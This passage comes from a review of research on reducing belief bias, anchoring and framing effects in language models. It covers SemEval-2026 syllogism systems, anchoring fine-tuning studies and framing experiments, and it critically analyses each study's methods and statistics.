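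Most of the training data came from a program that generates syllogisms in 256 forms, combining 64 premise patterns with four types of conclusion. The program took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words in chains such as car, vehicle and artifact. Syllogisms that followed a chain were believable, and those that mixed chains or used random nouns were not. The team also added rephrased items, with sentences like "Every x is, without exception, a y", and "symbolic" items, which replace nouns with variables or gibberish and so resemble the invented-word training. The training set for Subtask 1 grew from 960 original items to 23,524. The set for Subtask 4, which included translations into the other eleven languages, had 648,632.

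The organisers released training data only in English, to test what systems could do with few resources in the other languages. The team translated its data into every test language, so its multilingual results don't show whether a correction learned in English carries over to a language such as Bengali.

The team also changed what the training minimises, from the usual average error to a sum of three terms:

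total loss = group loss + λ × bias penalty + γ × consistency loss

The group loss is a weighted sum of the model's losses on the four groups and two further groups of symbolic items. After each update, training multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the strength of the adjustment, and then rescales the weights. Groups on which the model does badly therefore count for more. In the multilingual subtasks, each language has its own six groups, making 72 in total.

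The bias penalty imitates the contest's content effect, but it compares the model's average confidence in each group instead of its accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the weights. The paper's formula doesn't specify what the confidence refers to. If it is confidence in the correct verdict, the penalty falls as the groups become equal, as intended. If it is the probability of "valid", which a classifier of this kind normally outputs, half of the penalty would be largest when the model separates valid from invalid arguments perfectly, so the penalty would partly work against the task.

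The consistency loss directly targets transfer to other phrasings. It compares the model's verdicts on a simple syllogism and a rephrased version, and grows as the two diverge. For example, it pushes the model to treat "If something is A, then it is B" like "All A are B".

The team kept λ and η at zero for the first pass through the data so that the model could learn some logic before training began to equalise the groups.

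### Results with and without the extra terms

The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of wrong answers.

| Subtask and training | Wrong answers | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no extra terms | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, no extra terms | 2 | 2.13 | 45.99 |
| 2, bias penalty | 3 | 3.19 | 40.13 |
| 2, group loss and bias penalty | 4 | 4.26 | 36.42 |
| 2, all three terms | 1 | 1.06 | 57.53 |
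| 2, all three terms, larger model | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3, no extra terms | 17 | 8.29 | 28.23 |
| 3, bias penalty | 2 | 1.04 | 57.74 |
| 3, bias penalty and HANS data | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On plain English syllogisms, ordinary training already gave a perfect score, so the extra terms could not improve it. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the model and the generated data were sufficient. They don't report results for a model trained only on the organisers' 960 items, so it isn't clear how much of the score came from the generated data and how much from the model's earlier training on inference.

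For Subtask 2, they conclude that the bias penalty does harm without a consistency term, and that the ability to ignore irrelevant premises "scales directly with model parameters". The bias penalty added only one wrong answer and the larger model removed only one, though the scores make both effects look large. Each configuration was run only once, and a difference of one or two answers could easily disappear in a second run.

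In the twelve-language results, adding the bias penalty reduced wrong answers from 17 to 2. Without the penalty, the content effect was 8.29 points, nearly twice the 4.6 that chance would produce at that accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that changing the loss can help, though without the four group accuracies, part of the original effect could come from a tendency to favor one verdict. The last two errors disappeared when the team added HANS, a dataset built to expose models that rely on word overlap.

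Shaikh and colleagues also report that training with symbolic items "consistently" gave better results, which would support the idea behind invented-word training, but their figures are mixed. With only the bias penalty, the model made two mistakes when trained with symbolic items and one when trained without them. With all the terms and HANS, it made one mistake when trained with them and three without.

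### Twelve languages with irrelevant premises

Subtask 4 was much harder for the system. On the original multilingual test, the configurations had accuracies of 84% to 88% and content effects of 5 to 8 points. The official entry had an accuracy of 89.06%, a content effect of 2.89 and a score of 37.78, which put it sixth.

The paper is inconsistent about which configuration earned the score of 37.78. The text attributes it to the model trained with only the bias penalty, but in the results table that model scores 25.98 on the original languages and 41.43 on an English translation by ChatGPT. The table lists 37.78 for the best English model from Subtask 2, applied to the translation. The accuracy, F1 and content effect in that row all match the official figures in the abstract, so the table is probably right. But the text describes the translation as an analysis done after the competition,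 which doesn't fit with an official score on translated text.

If the table is right, it provides a test of transfer. The same model made no mistakes on 190 English syllogisms with irrelevant premises but 21 on 192 translated ones. The model may have depended on the contest's usual English phrasing, which ChatGPT's translations wouldn't reproduce exactly. The translations may also have changed the meaning of some quantifiers. The Charles University system relies on a logic solver and used a different model for translation, yet its accuracy also fell between the same two subtasks, from 97.37% to 84.90%. The fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

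The evidence that the system made more mistakes of all kinds is firmer than the evidence that belief bias came back. An unbiased system with 89% accuracy should show a content effect of about 5.1 on average, well above the official entry's 2.89. Three configurations showed effects of 7 to 8 points on the original languages, somewhat above the expected 5 to 6, but not by enough to establish a bias.

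The starting model also differed. For Subtask 4, the team used Microsoft's original version of the multilingual model, which seems not to have been trained beforehand to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the decline may therefore come from the starting model rather than from the number of languages or the irrelevant premises. The consistency loss gave the best result on the original languages, 88.02%, even though the team had only enough computing power to train that version on about 4% of its data.

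### What a perfect score requires

A perfect score on Subtask 1 is strong evidence against a large belief bias on that kind of item. An over-corrected model would also have lost points, on the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A small bias could still go unnoticed, because a system with a true error rate of 6% in one group would answer all 48 of that group's items correctly about one time in twenty.

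The larger limitation is that, according to SemEval's description of the subtask, the test contains "the same types of syllogisms" as the training data. The Habib University team's generator also covered all 256 forms. A model could therefore have memorised the verdict for each form, as it could have with the invented-word training.

In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used text-matching rules and a language model to identify the form of each syllogism, then looked it up in a table of the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic. This scored 100 on Subtask 1, so the subtask can be solved by understanding varied sentences and knowing those 24 forms. The fine-tuned model's perfect score doesn't show whether it works the same way.

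The contest tests transfer to new nouns and phrasings, but not to arguments with an extra step or questions that ask what follows from a set of premises. The Habib University model couldn't answer such a question, because it can only produce a verdict and, in two subtasks, a selection of premises. Its success shows that researchers can train a specialised classifier to ignore belief, but not that the same training would make a chatbot less biased when it meets a bad argument in the middle of another task.

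### Fine-tuning general language models

Other teams fine-tuned generative models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added training items in which abstract placeholders replace the real-world nouns. The model reached 96.34% accuracy on Subtask 1, with seven wrong answers. Its content effect was 2.15, below the 3.1 points that an unbiased system with the same accuracy would be expected to show. The team found this training more robust than prompting and several other methods, including training on preferred and rejected answers.

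The same paper shows that specialised training may add little for strong models. A general model that the team used through a commercial interface, and did not fine-tune, made only one mistake. Li and colleagues then replaced that answer with the fine-tuned model's and obtained a perfect result. Since the fine-tuned model was wrong on seven other items, the two models must have disagreed on eight. The perfect result is meaningful only if the rule for choosing between their answers didn't depend on knowing the correct ones.

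Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on step-by-step reasoning examples, combined with symbolic abstractions and an optimised prompt. The best score was 31.16, and Llama 3.1 reached 31.01 with the same method. Both scores come from items the team held out from the training data, so they aren't directly comparable with official test scores. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports 27.80 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language.

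All of these entries train on some kind of abstract notation, but their scores range from under 30 to about 45. Differences in model, data and test could explain this spread, and the score exaggerates small differences near the top. The results are not evidence that replacing nouns with symbols is enough by itself.

### Giving the verdict to a logic solver

Some teams avoided the bias by not using a language model to judge whether an argument is valid. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system in which Qwen3 4B translates each sentence into logical notation, and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, then determines whether the conclusion follows. Prover9 uses only the logical form, so an argument's content can affect the result only by causing a faulty translation.

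The team tested the parts of the system separately on 500 of the training items.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B judges the syllogism | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Qwen3 4B translates, then judges the formulas | 79.22% | 20.21 |
| Qwen3 4B translates, Prover9 judges | 95.83% | 2.28 |

The successful system didn't reduce the language model's own bias. Translating the argument into logic didn't help while the model still made the decision, perhaps because the formulas kept the original words as names. Someone who asked the same model about an argument directly, without the prover, would get the same errors as before, whereas fine-tuning is at least meant to change the model itself.

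A solver-based system also interprets wording literally. The team attributes only four of the system's ten errors on the Subtask 1 test to clear mistakes in translation. The other six occurred because the system interpreted certain sentences differently from the contest's convention. In the contest, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flower is a plant, but the system interpreted such sentences to mean that not every flower is a plant. A fine-tuned model can learn the convention from the training answers, which may explain some of its advantage over a solver. The team also found ten wrong labels in the 500 training items, though it saw none of that type in the test.

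In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model extract the structure of each syllogism and passed it to the solver Z3. The solver's verdicts were correct for 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones. The gap comes from translation errors. If the language model misreads a sentence in a valid argument, the conclusion usually no longer follows, while a misread invalid argument usually stays invalid. One misread premise was "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass.

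Z3 alone had a content effect of 26.28, nearly all of which came from the gap in its accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Its accuracy differed between believable and unbelievable arguments by only about three points when they were valid and one point when they were invalid, so the large content effect is not evidence of a severe belief bias.

Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used Z3 only to settle close votes. Five combinations of models and prompts judged each syllogism, and Z3 decided when they split three to two, which happened on 76 of the 960 training items. It overturned the majority 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, and the content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85. The researchers interpret this as support for their idea that the models disagree where belief misleads some of them. But each accuracy and content effect is an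 average over tests of 192 items, and an unbiased system with similar accuracy would be expected to show a content effect of about 4 on tests of that size. All 11 wrong reversals rejected valid arguments, eight of which had unbelievable content.

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a related approach that rewrites each argument in a standard form and applies fixed rules to it. The paper presents this as a simpler alternative to heavy fine-tuning, which is reasonable for anyone who only needs verdicts on syllogisms. Solvers like Prover9 can also handle longer arguments and unfamiliar forms without new training, as long as the translation is right, though the contest didn't test this. The approach has no obvious counterpart for anchoring or framing, because no program can compute the right answer to those questions from their structure.

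## Anchoring: fine-tuning on unbiased answers

No program can compute the right answers to anchoring questions, so researchers who train against this bias need another source of good answers. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs*, used the models' own unbiased answers. They fine-tuned two models and compared fine-tuning with several prompts. Fine-tuning had little effect, though the way they calculated the totals makes the size of that effect hard to determine.

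### Two kinds of anchor

The researchers built SynAnchors, a dataset of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted questions from human examples, and people then filtered them and looked up the true values. The researchers chose questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is.

Sixty of the questions use a two-step procedure like Tversky and Kahneman's, in which the model first says whether a figure is higher or lower than an anchor and then gives its own estimate. One of them is about how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use each year, which is 6.9 billion cubic metres. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a low anchor and 100 times with a high one. For the avocado question, the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85.

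The other 40 questions come after an unrelated number. In one, the prompt gives the number of notifications on your phone as 514 and then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (the true answer is 15). The researchers ran each of these questions 100 times with the unrelated number and 100 times without it.

### The anchoring index

For the "higher or lower" questions, the researchers used an index from psychology:

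anchoring index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model's median estimates for avocado water were 5.0 after the low anchor and 8.6 after the high one (both medians are invented). The index would be (8.6 − 5.0) / (10.85 − 3.65) = 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5. A model that ignored the anchors would score 0, and one whose median estimates were as far apart as the anchors would score 1. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between the two sets of estimates was statistically significant.

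For irrelevant numbers, the measure was the change in the answer divided by the answer given without the number. A question counted as anchored if the average change was above 20% and statistically significant.

Across eleven models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. If training lowered a question's index from 0.41 to 0.39, it would no longer count as anchored, but a question whose index fell from 0.9 to 0.5 still would. Measuring how an anchor shifts the probabilities of possible answers is more sensitive, and *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) did this for six open models.

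Huang and colleagues' two measures also don't distinguish answers that move toward the anchor from answers that move away from it. If a model lowered its estimate of the Eiffel Tower's shrinkage from 20 to 10 centimetres after seeing the anchor 514, the question could count as anchored, even though 10 is further from 514. An over-corrected model would therefore be scored as biased.

The comparison for irrelevant numbers has another weakness. The prompt without the anchor omits the whole sentence about notifications, so the odd sentence, rather than the number in it, might have changed the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the sentence and replacing the number with a string of Xs.

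### Results of fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on what they call each model's "unbiased conversations", using rank-64 LoRA for three epochs. The table shows the share of questions counted as anchored. It also includes the prompt that worked best for Llama, an instruction to set its own criteria before answering.

| Model and method | "Higher or lower" | Irrelevant number | All questions |
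|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama, own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, original | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 43.3% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, own criteria first | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning didn't change the share of anchored "higher or lower" questions in either model. The average index stayed at 0.394 for Llama and went from 0.463 to 0.464 for Qwen.

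Irrelevant numbers anchored Qwen on 14 of 40 questions before fine-tuning and 11 after. If only three questions changed status, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Qwen's average shift rose from 0.233 to 0.252, so the model didn't clearly become less sensitive to irrelevant numbers.

Llama's improvement is even less certain. The percentages correspond to 11 anchored questions out of 38 before training and 9 out of 36 afterwards. The researchers excluded questions that produced too few usable answers, which removed two more questions after training. If both had been anchored before, their exclusion would explain the entire fall.

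### Why the totals understate any effect

The researchers split the questions into a training set and a test set, but they didn't report the test set alone. According to the paper's appendix, they kept the original model's results for the training questions and merged them with the fine-tuned model's results for the test questions. (The caption of the results table says that the figures exclude the training questions. But Qwen's 27.5% can't come from fewer than 40 questions, which is the full set of irrelevant-number questions, so the appendix is probably right.)

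Merging dilutes any effect, because the results for the training questions can't change. If 20 of the 40 irrelevant-number questions were in the test set, Qwen's three fewer anchored answers would be a fall of 15 percentage points on that set, compared with 7.5 across all 40. If eight were, the fall would be 37.5 points. The paper doesn't give the size of the split, so readers can't calculate the fall on the test set.

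Dilution can't explain the result on the "higher or lower" questions, though. If the total number of anchored questions stayed the same and the training questions couldn't change, the number of them in the test set must also have stayed the same. But the result is weak evidence if the test set contained only a few anchored questions.

The researchers also write in the appendix that they trained on the dataset's "unbiased questions". If this means questions on which the model wasn't anchored before training, then all 14 of Qwen's anchored questions were in the test set, and training reduced their number by only three. The training examples would also have contained no errors for the model to correct.

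Even a large improvement would have shown only limited transfer, because the test questions had the same format as the training questions. The researchers didn't test the fine-tuned models with anchors in a different position or wording, or in longer tasks. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that biases mitigated in one context often return in another. This experiment couldn't show whether that happens with anchoring.

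### Asking for independent criteria

A prompt called Anti-DP, short for "anti-dual-process", worked better. After the usual conversation, the model gets an instruction to work out how it would judge the question without a reference value. It then writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and answers again.

On "higher or lower" questions, this fine-tuning halved Llama's share of anchored answers and reduced Qwen's by about nine points. With irrelevant numbers, however, the share rose in both models. Llama still improved overall, but Qwen did not. The paper mentions the increase with irrelevant numbers for Qwen but not for Llama, whose average shift did fall slightly, from 0.270 to 0.250.

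Some of the increase may come from how the researchers measured anchoring. When they gave Llama relevant background facts, its anchoring rate on irrelevant numbers rose from 29.0% to 62.2%. Useful facts seem unlikely to double the influence of an unrelated number. But if the researchers compared these answers with the model's original answers, given without the facts, any changed answer would count as anchoring, even an improved one. The paper doesn't specify whether they did. Alternatively, the facts themselves may have acted as anchors, since some contained numbers, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK.

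Simpler prompts had little effect. Asking Qwen to rethink its answer increased its share on "higher or lower" questions only from 43.3% to 55.0%. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on questions with a hint from a supposed expert. Step-by-step reasoning, reflection and an instruction to ignore the hint all failed to reduce anchoring effectively. Giving the model both a high and a low hint worked better in at least one case. GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 without a hint, 13.52 or 8.73 with one hint and step-by-step reasoning, and 10.07 with both hints. Using two hints can work only if they lie on either side of the model's own estimate.

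Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which is nearly the opposite of Anti-DP. This reduced the bias in all five of his anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Kraishan's finding that longer deliberation didn't reduce anchoring also casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' view that reasoning helps. They base that view partly on the low shares for two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B (22.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 (25.0%), but these models also differ from the others in size and training. Kraishan avoided that problem by varying deliberation within each model, although GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer however many he allowed.

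### Where the anchor acts inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the point at which the anchor affects Llama's answer, using a method called causal tracing. They first ran a prompt normally and recorded the model's internal state for each word at each layer. They then added random noise to important words, such as the anchor, and ran the prompt again. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded state of one word at one layer. The more this brought the output back towards the original, the more the answer depended on that state:

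recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of output probabilities differ.

The states for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before layer 16 of the model's 32. The researchers conclude that anchoring is "shallow", and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites this as a finding about language models in general. But the evidence comes from ten questions in one model, and it may show only where the model processes the anchor. Once the model has passed the number on to the states for later words, the state at the anchor no longer matters, even if the biased estimate forms much later.

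Owusu and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions to trace the connections that make a model favour the anchor over the correct answer. By this method, the connections were concentrated in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

The study also found that high and low anchors acted through nearly the same connections, so a correction learned from one might carry over to the other. However, general instruction training changed which connections mattered most, so a correction aimed at specific connections in one version of a model might not work in another. The study didn't train any models against anchoring, so both implications are untested.

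### When an anchor is useful information

The anchors in the "higher or lower" questions are between half and twice the true value. A model that knows little about avocado farming could improve its estimate by moving towards either anchor, 3.65 or 10.85, so some of what the study counts as bias may be good judgement.

The index itself shows how this can happen. Suppose a model combines its own estimate with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight of w:

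final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If its own estimate is the same in both conditions, the difference between the two final estimates is w × (high anchor − low anchor). The index is therefore equal to w. For two independent sources without systematic error, the best weight depends on how far each is typically off:

w = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (anchor error)²)

The two avocado anchors miss the true figure by 3.25 and 3.95. If a model's own estimates were typically off by about as much, it should give the anchor half the weight. Its index would then be 0.5, and the study would count it as biased.

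The main objection is that the prompt gives no source for the anchors, so the model has no information about how accurate they are. A careful reader might reasonably ignore such a number. On the other hand, people who ask whether something costs more or less than a certain amount usually pick a plausible amount. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune avoided this ambiguity because participants could see that the number was random.

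Shifts caused by the phone notifications can't be defended this way, because the notifications have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. Fine-tuning may have slightly reduced these clear errors, while the prompt about independent criteria increased them and reduced shifts that might have been helpful. A better test would include look-alikes in which the number is real evidence, and would also measure whether the final estimates were closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues could have measured this using the true values in their dataset.

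Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that irrelevant numbers shift models' answers less when the models are confident, whether or not the answers are right. Training a model on its own answers could therefore reduce anchoring by making it more confident, without improving its estimates. Measuring only how far the estimates move can't rule this out, which is another reason to measure accuracy.

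### Anchoring in negotiation

Few, if any, other published studies train a model specifically to resist anchoring. Fine-tuning on numerical forecasts targets a different bias, the tendency to extrapolate too far from past values. Research on negotiation, where the first price acts as an anchor, mostly measures the effect or trains models to get better deals.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told sellers in simulated price negotiations to exploit anchoring, and found that anchoring influenced language models as it does people. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices.

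Here too, some movement towards the anchor is reasonable, because an offer can reveal what the other side will accept. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), different types of buyer made different opening offers, so a seller could learn something about the buyer from the offer. But the final payment terms stayed close to the opening proposal whatever the type of buyer, which is harder to explain as learning.

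Changing the anchors instead of the model can also reduce anchoring. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* describes agents that negotiate over network capacity and tend to stick to their first proposals. The remedy is to randomise those proposals.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer model, which learned to use anchors itself. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer opened with a low offer, raised it gradually and settled at $30, below the $35 the seller had asked for. Reinforcement learning that rewards good deals might also teach a model to resist the other side's anchors. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the seller's opening price, then repeat the test in a kind of negotiation the model hadn't practised.

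## Framing: training on differently worded versions of the same problem

Framing looks easier to train against than anchoring because the trainer doesn't need to know the right answer. The trainer would only need to show a model two wordings of the same problem and reward it for giving the same answer to both. But no published study appears to have done this with gain and loss versions of a risky choice, so we don't know whether fine-tuning can correct the classic framing effect. In the closest study, researchers changed a model's weights to make it more easily swayed by wording.

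### Three meanings of framing

Researchers use "framing" for at least three things. Risky-choice framing presents a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble in terms of gains or losses, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing involves no gamble and describes a single property positively or negatively, for example by giving an operation's survival rate as 90% or its mortality rate as 10%. The word can also refer to tone or authority, for example when an unnamed expert backs a claim. A correction for one kind of framing may not affect the others.

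Recent models still show risky-choice framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four scenarios about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. All six models chose the certain option less often in the loss version. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers had turned off Gemini's reasoning step, and they cite a comparison of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to the wording but reasoning models were not.

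*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests something closer to attribute framing by stating the same probability as a gain or a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. The wording changed the recommendation in 32% of cases across seven models. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no.

### FrameRef: making a model accept false claims

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to induce sensitivity to tone and authority rather than remove it, because they wanted to simulate readers who fall for misinformation in a particular style.

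The FrameRef dataset starts from 191,817 claims that people had labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige. The authoritative version of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas", for example, attributes the claim to "a widely recognized authority on historical figures". A second model filtered out rewrites that changed what the claim asserted.

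The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune models to answer "SUPPORTS" or "REFUTES". They gave some training examples less weight than others:

loss = −Σ wᵢ log p(correct labelᵢ | claimᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is α for false claims in the target style and 1 for everything else. With α = 0.3, wrongly accepting a false authoritative claim adds only 30% as much to the training loss as the same mistake on another claim. All labels stay correct. The researchers had also tried labelling false claims in the target style as true, but the model then answered "SUPPORTS" too often in general and its performance fell sharply.

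The Habib University team used a related method for the opposite purpose, giving more weight to the groups of syllogisms on which its model performed worst.

### The stability checks

De Lima and colleagues wanted the model to accept more false claims in one style without changing otherwise. They call a combination of α and training-set size stable if it raises the mean probability of "SUPPORTS" on false claims in the target style by some minimum amount and keeps balanced accuracy nearly the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

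Both tests compare the model with one fine-tuned at α = 1, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes how readily a model accepts claims. Llama-3.1-8B gave false claims a mean "SUPPORTS" probability of 0.515 after training on 15,000 examples and 0.750 after 200,000. The researchers chose 15,000 examples to avoid the larger distortions. With α = 0.3, balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.015 and confidence stayed about the same, while the probability for the target style rose by up to 0.053.

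These checks can't distinguish a change limited to one style from a general change. If a model becomes slightly more likely to accept every claim, its accuracy rises on true claims about as much as it falls on false ones, so its balanced accuracy hardly changes. The comparison models also scored only 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall.

The paper's results for each style show how selective the training was. The table gives the change in the mean probability of "SUPPORTS" on false claims, compared with models trained at α = 1. The last column averages the four other styles and the original wording.

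| Style with reduced loss | Change in that style | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.052 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.033 |

The two columns are almost identical. Reducing the loss on authoritative claims made the model a little more willing to accept false claims of every kind, including those in their original wording. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge some spillover between styles but describe the shifts as concentrated around related styles, which these figures don't support.

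They also reduced the loss on a matching number of false claims chosen at random. This raised the probability by 0.109 overall, about twice the largest effect of targeting a style. The increase ranged from 0.013 on emotional claims to 0.208 on prestige claims, so the random treatment had a less even effect than the targeted ones.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, lowering α reduced the measured probability of accepting false claims, but that measure may be unreliable for this model. After ordinary fine-tuning on 25,000 examples, Mistral accepted 85% of false claims, yet its mean probability of "SUPPORTS" for false claims was only 0.32. That is possible only if the probabilities of the two labels often add up to much less than one.

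### Small shifts under feedback

The researchers also ran a simulation in which each model judged 100 claims in a row. If the model accepted a claim, the next one was similar in topic or style, and if the accepted claim was false, the next one was false too. If the model rejected a claim, the next one was chosen at random. In a second version, without feedback, every claim was chosen at random.

A model's score was its total confidence in its correct answers minus its total confidence in its wrong ones. The researchers left out the models trained on the emotional style, which hadn't become more accepting.

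| Style with reduced loss | Score with feedback | Score without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 1) | 7.38 | 16.04 |
| Authoritative | 2.69 | 17.47 |
| Consensus | 5.56 | 16.05 |
| Prestige | 5.11 | 17.25 |
| Sensationalist | 3.86 | 17.97 |

With feedback, all four altered models did worse than the comparison model, but without it they did as well or slightly better. Under a second scoring rule, which gives confident mistakes a heavier penalty, the altered models still had a small disadvantage without feedback. De Lima and colleagues conclude that the training changed specific tendencies rather than making the models worse overall.

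Models that had become more accepting of all claims would show the same pattern. On a random mix of claims, accepting more helps with the true ones about as much as it hurts with the false ones. With feedback, each false claim that a model accepts brings another false claim, so accepting more can only hurt. The models trained on authoritative claims also didn't end up reading more of them. About 1,770 of every 10,000 claims they read were authoritative, compared with 1,780 for the comparison models.

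The experiment therefore shows that a small change in behaviour can add up when a model's answers affect what it sees next. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can change a model's response to one style alone. Training a model to resist authoritative false claims might have a similarly broad effect and make it doubt true claims too, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Changing prompts and activations

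Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, reduced framing effects using only prompts, with no training. They studied positive and negative wordings of stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". In their method, the model considers the alternative wording, writes itself guidelines for a fair answer, and revises its first response.

Framing disparity is the bias score on positively worded questions minus the score on negatively worded ones. On questions about disability from the BBQ benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Existing prompts against bias often lowered the average bias without closing this gap. On average across eight models, DeFrame reduced the disparity on BBQ by 92% and the bias score by 93%.

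The two reductions are not independent, because a model with no bias in either wording has no disparity. The BBQ questions in this test also omit the information needed to answer them, so "Unknown" is always correct, and a model that said "Unknown" more often would improve on both measures. Testing on questions whose text identifies the right person would show whether the model had become fairer or just more reluctant to answer.

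Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias* (a different team from that of the anchoring study), changed prompts and activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. They compared a model's activations under instructions that encourage a bias with those under instructions that discourage it, and took the average difference as a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from its activations:

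h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation, and α sets the strength of the change. This steering reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. It is hard to tell from the main results how well it worked on framing, though, because they combine many biases into four families. The researchers list framing under "information processing", but the dataset for that family covers option order and similar effects. The framing questions are in the dataset for the "judgment" family, along with questions on anchoring and 28 other biases.

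For the judgment family, debiasing prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Steering reduced biased responses by 28%, but it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than removing a representation of the bias.

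In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed which values a description emphasised, its time horizon, or how vivid it was. These changes are closer to changes in tone than to framing a choice as a gain or a loss. They reversed 28.6% of decisions on average, but ordinary paraphrases also reversed many. For Llama-3.1-8B, emphasising different values reversed 39.9% of decisions and paraphrases 18.0%, while vivid wording reversed no more than paraphrases did. The researchers' own method, which adjusts activations without fine-tuning, made the models more stable, whereas simple prompts and an existing steering method made them less stable.

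When a prompt gives only the probability of success or only that of failure, a simpler remedy is to state both. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, doing so reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%. The model itself remains as sensitive to framing as before when a user gives only one of the two numbers.

### Training on gain and loss pairs

The methods needed to train against risky-choice framing already exist. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to make a model give the same answer to different phrasings of a question. One adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between phrasings. Researchers have also trained models to give the same answer with and without other people's opinions in the prompt.

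For the disease problem, the penalty could be the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

penalty = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

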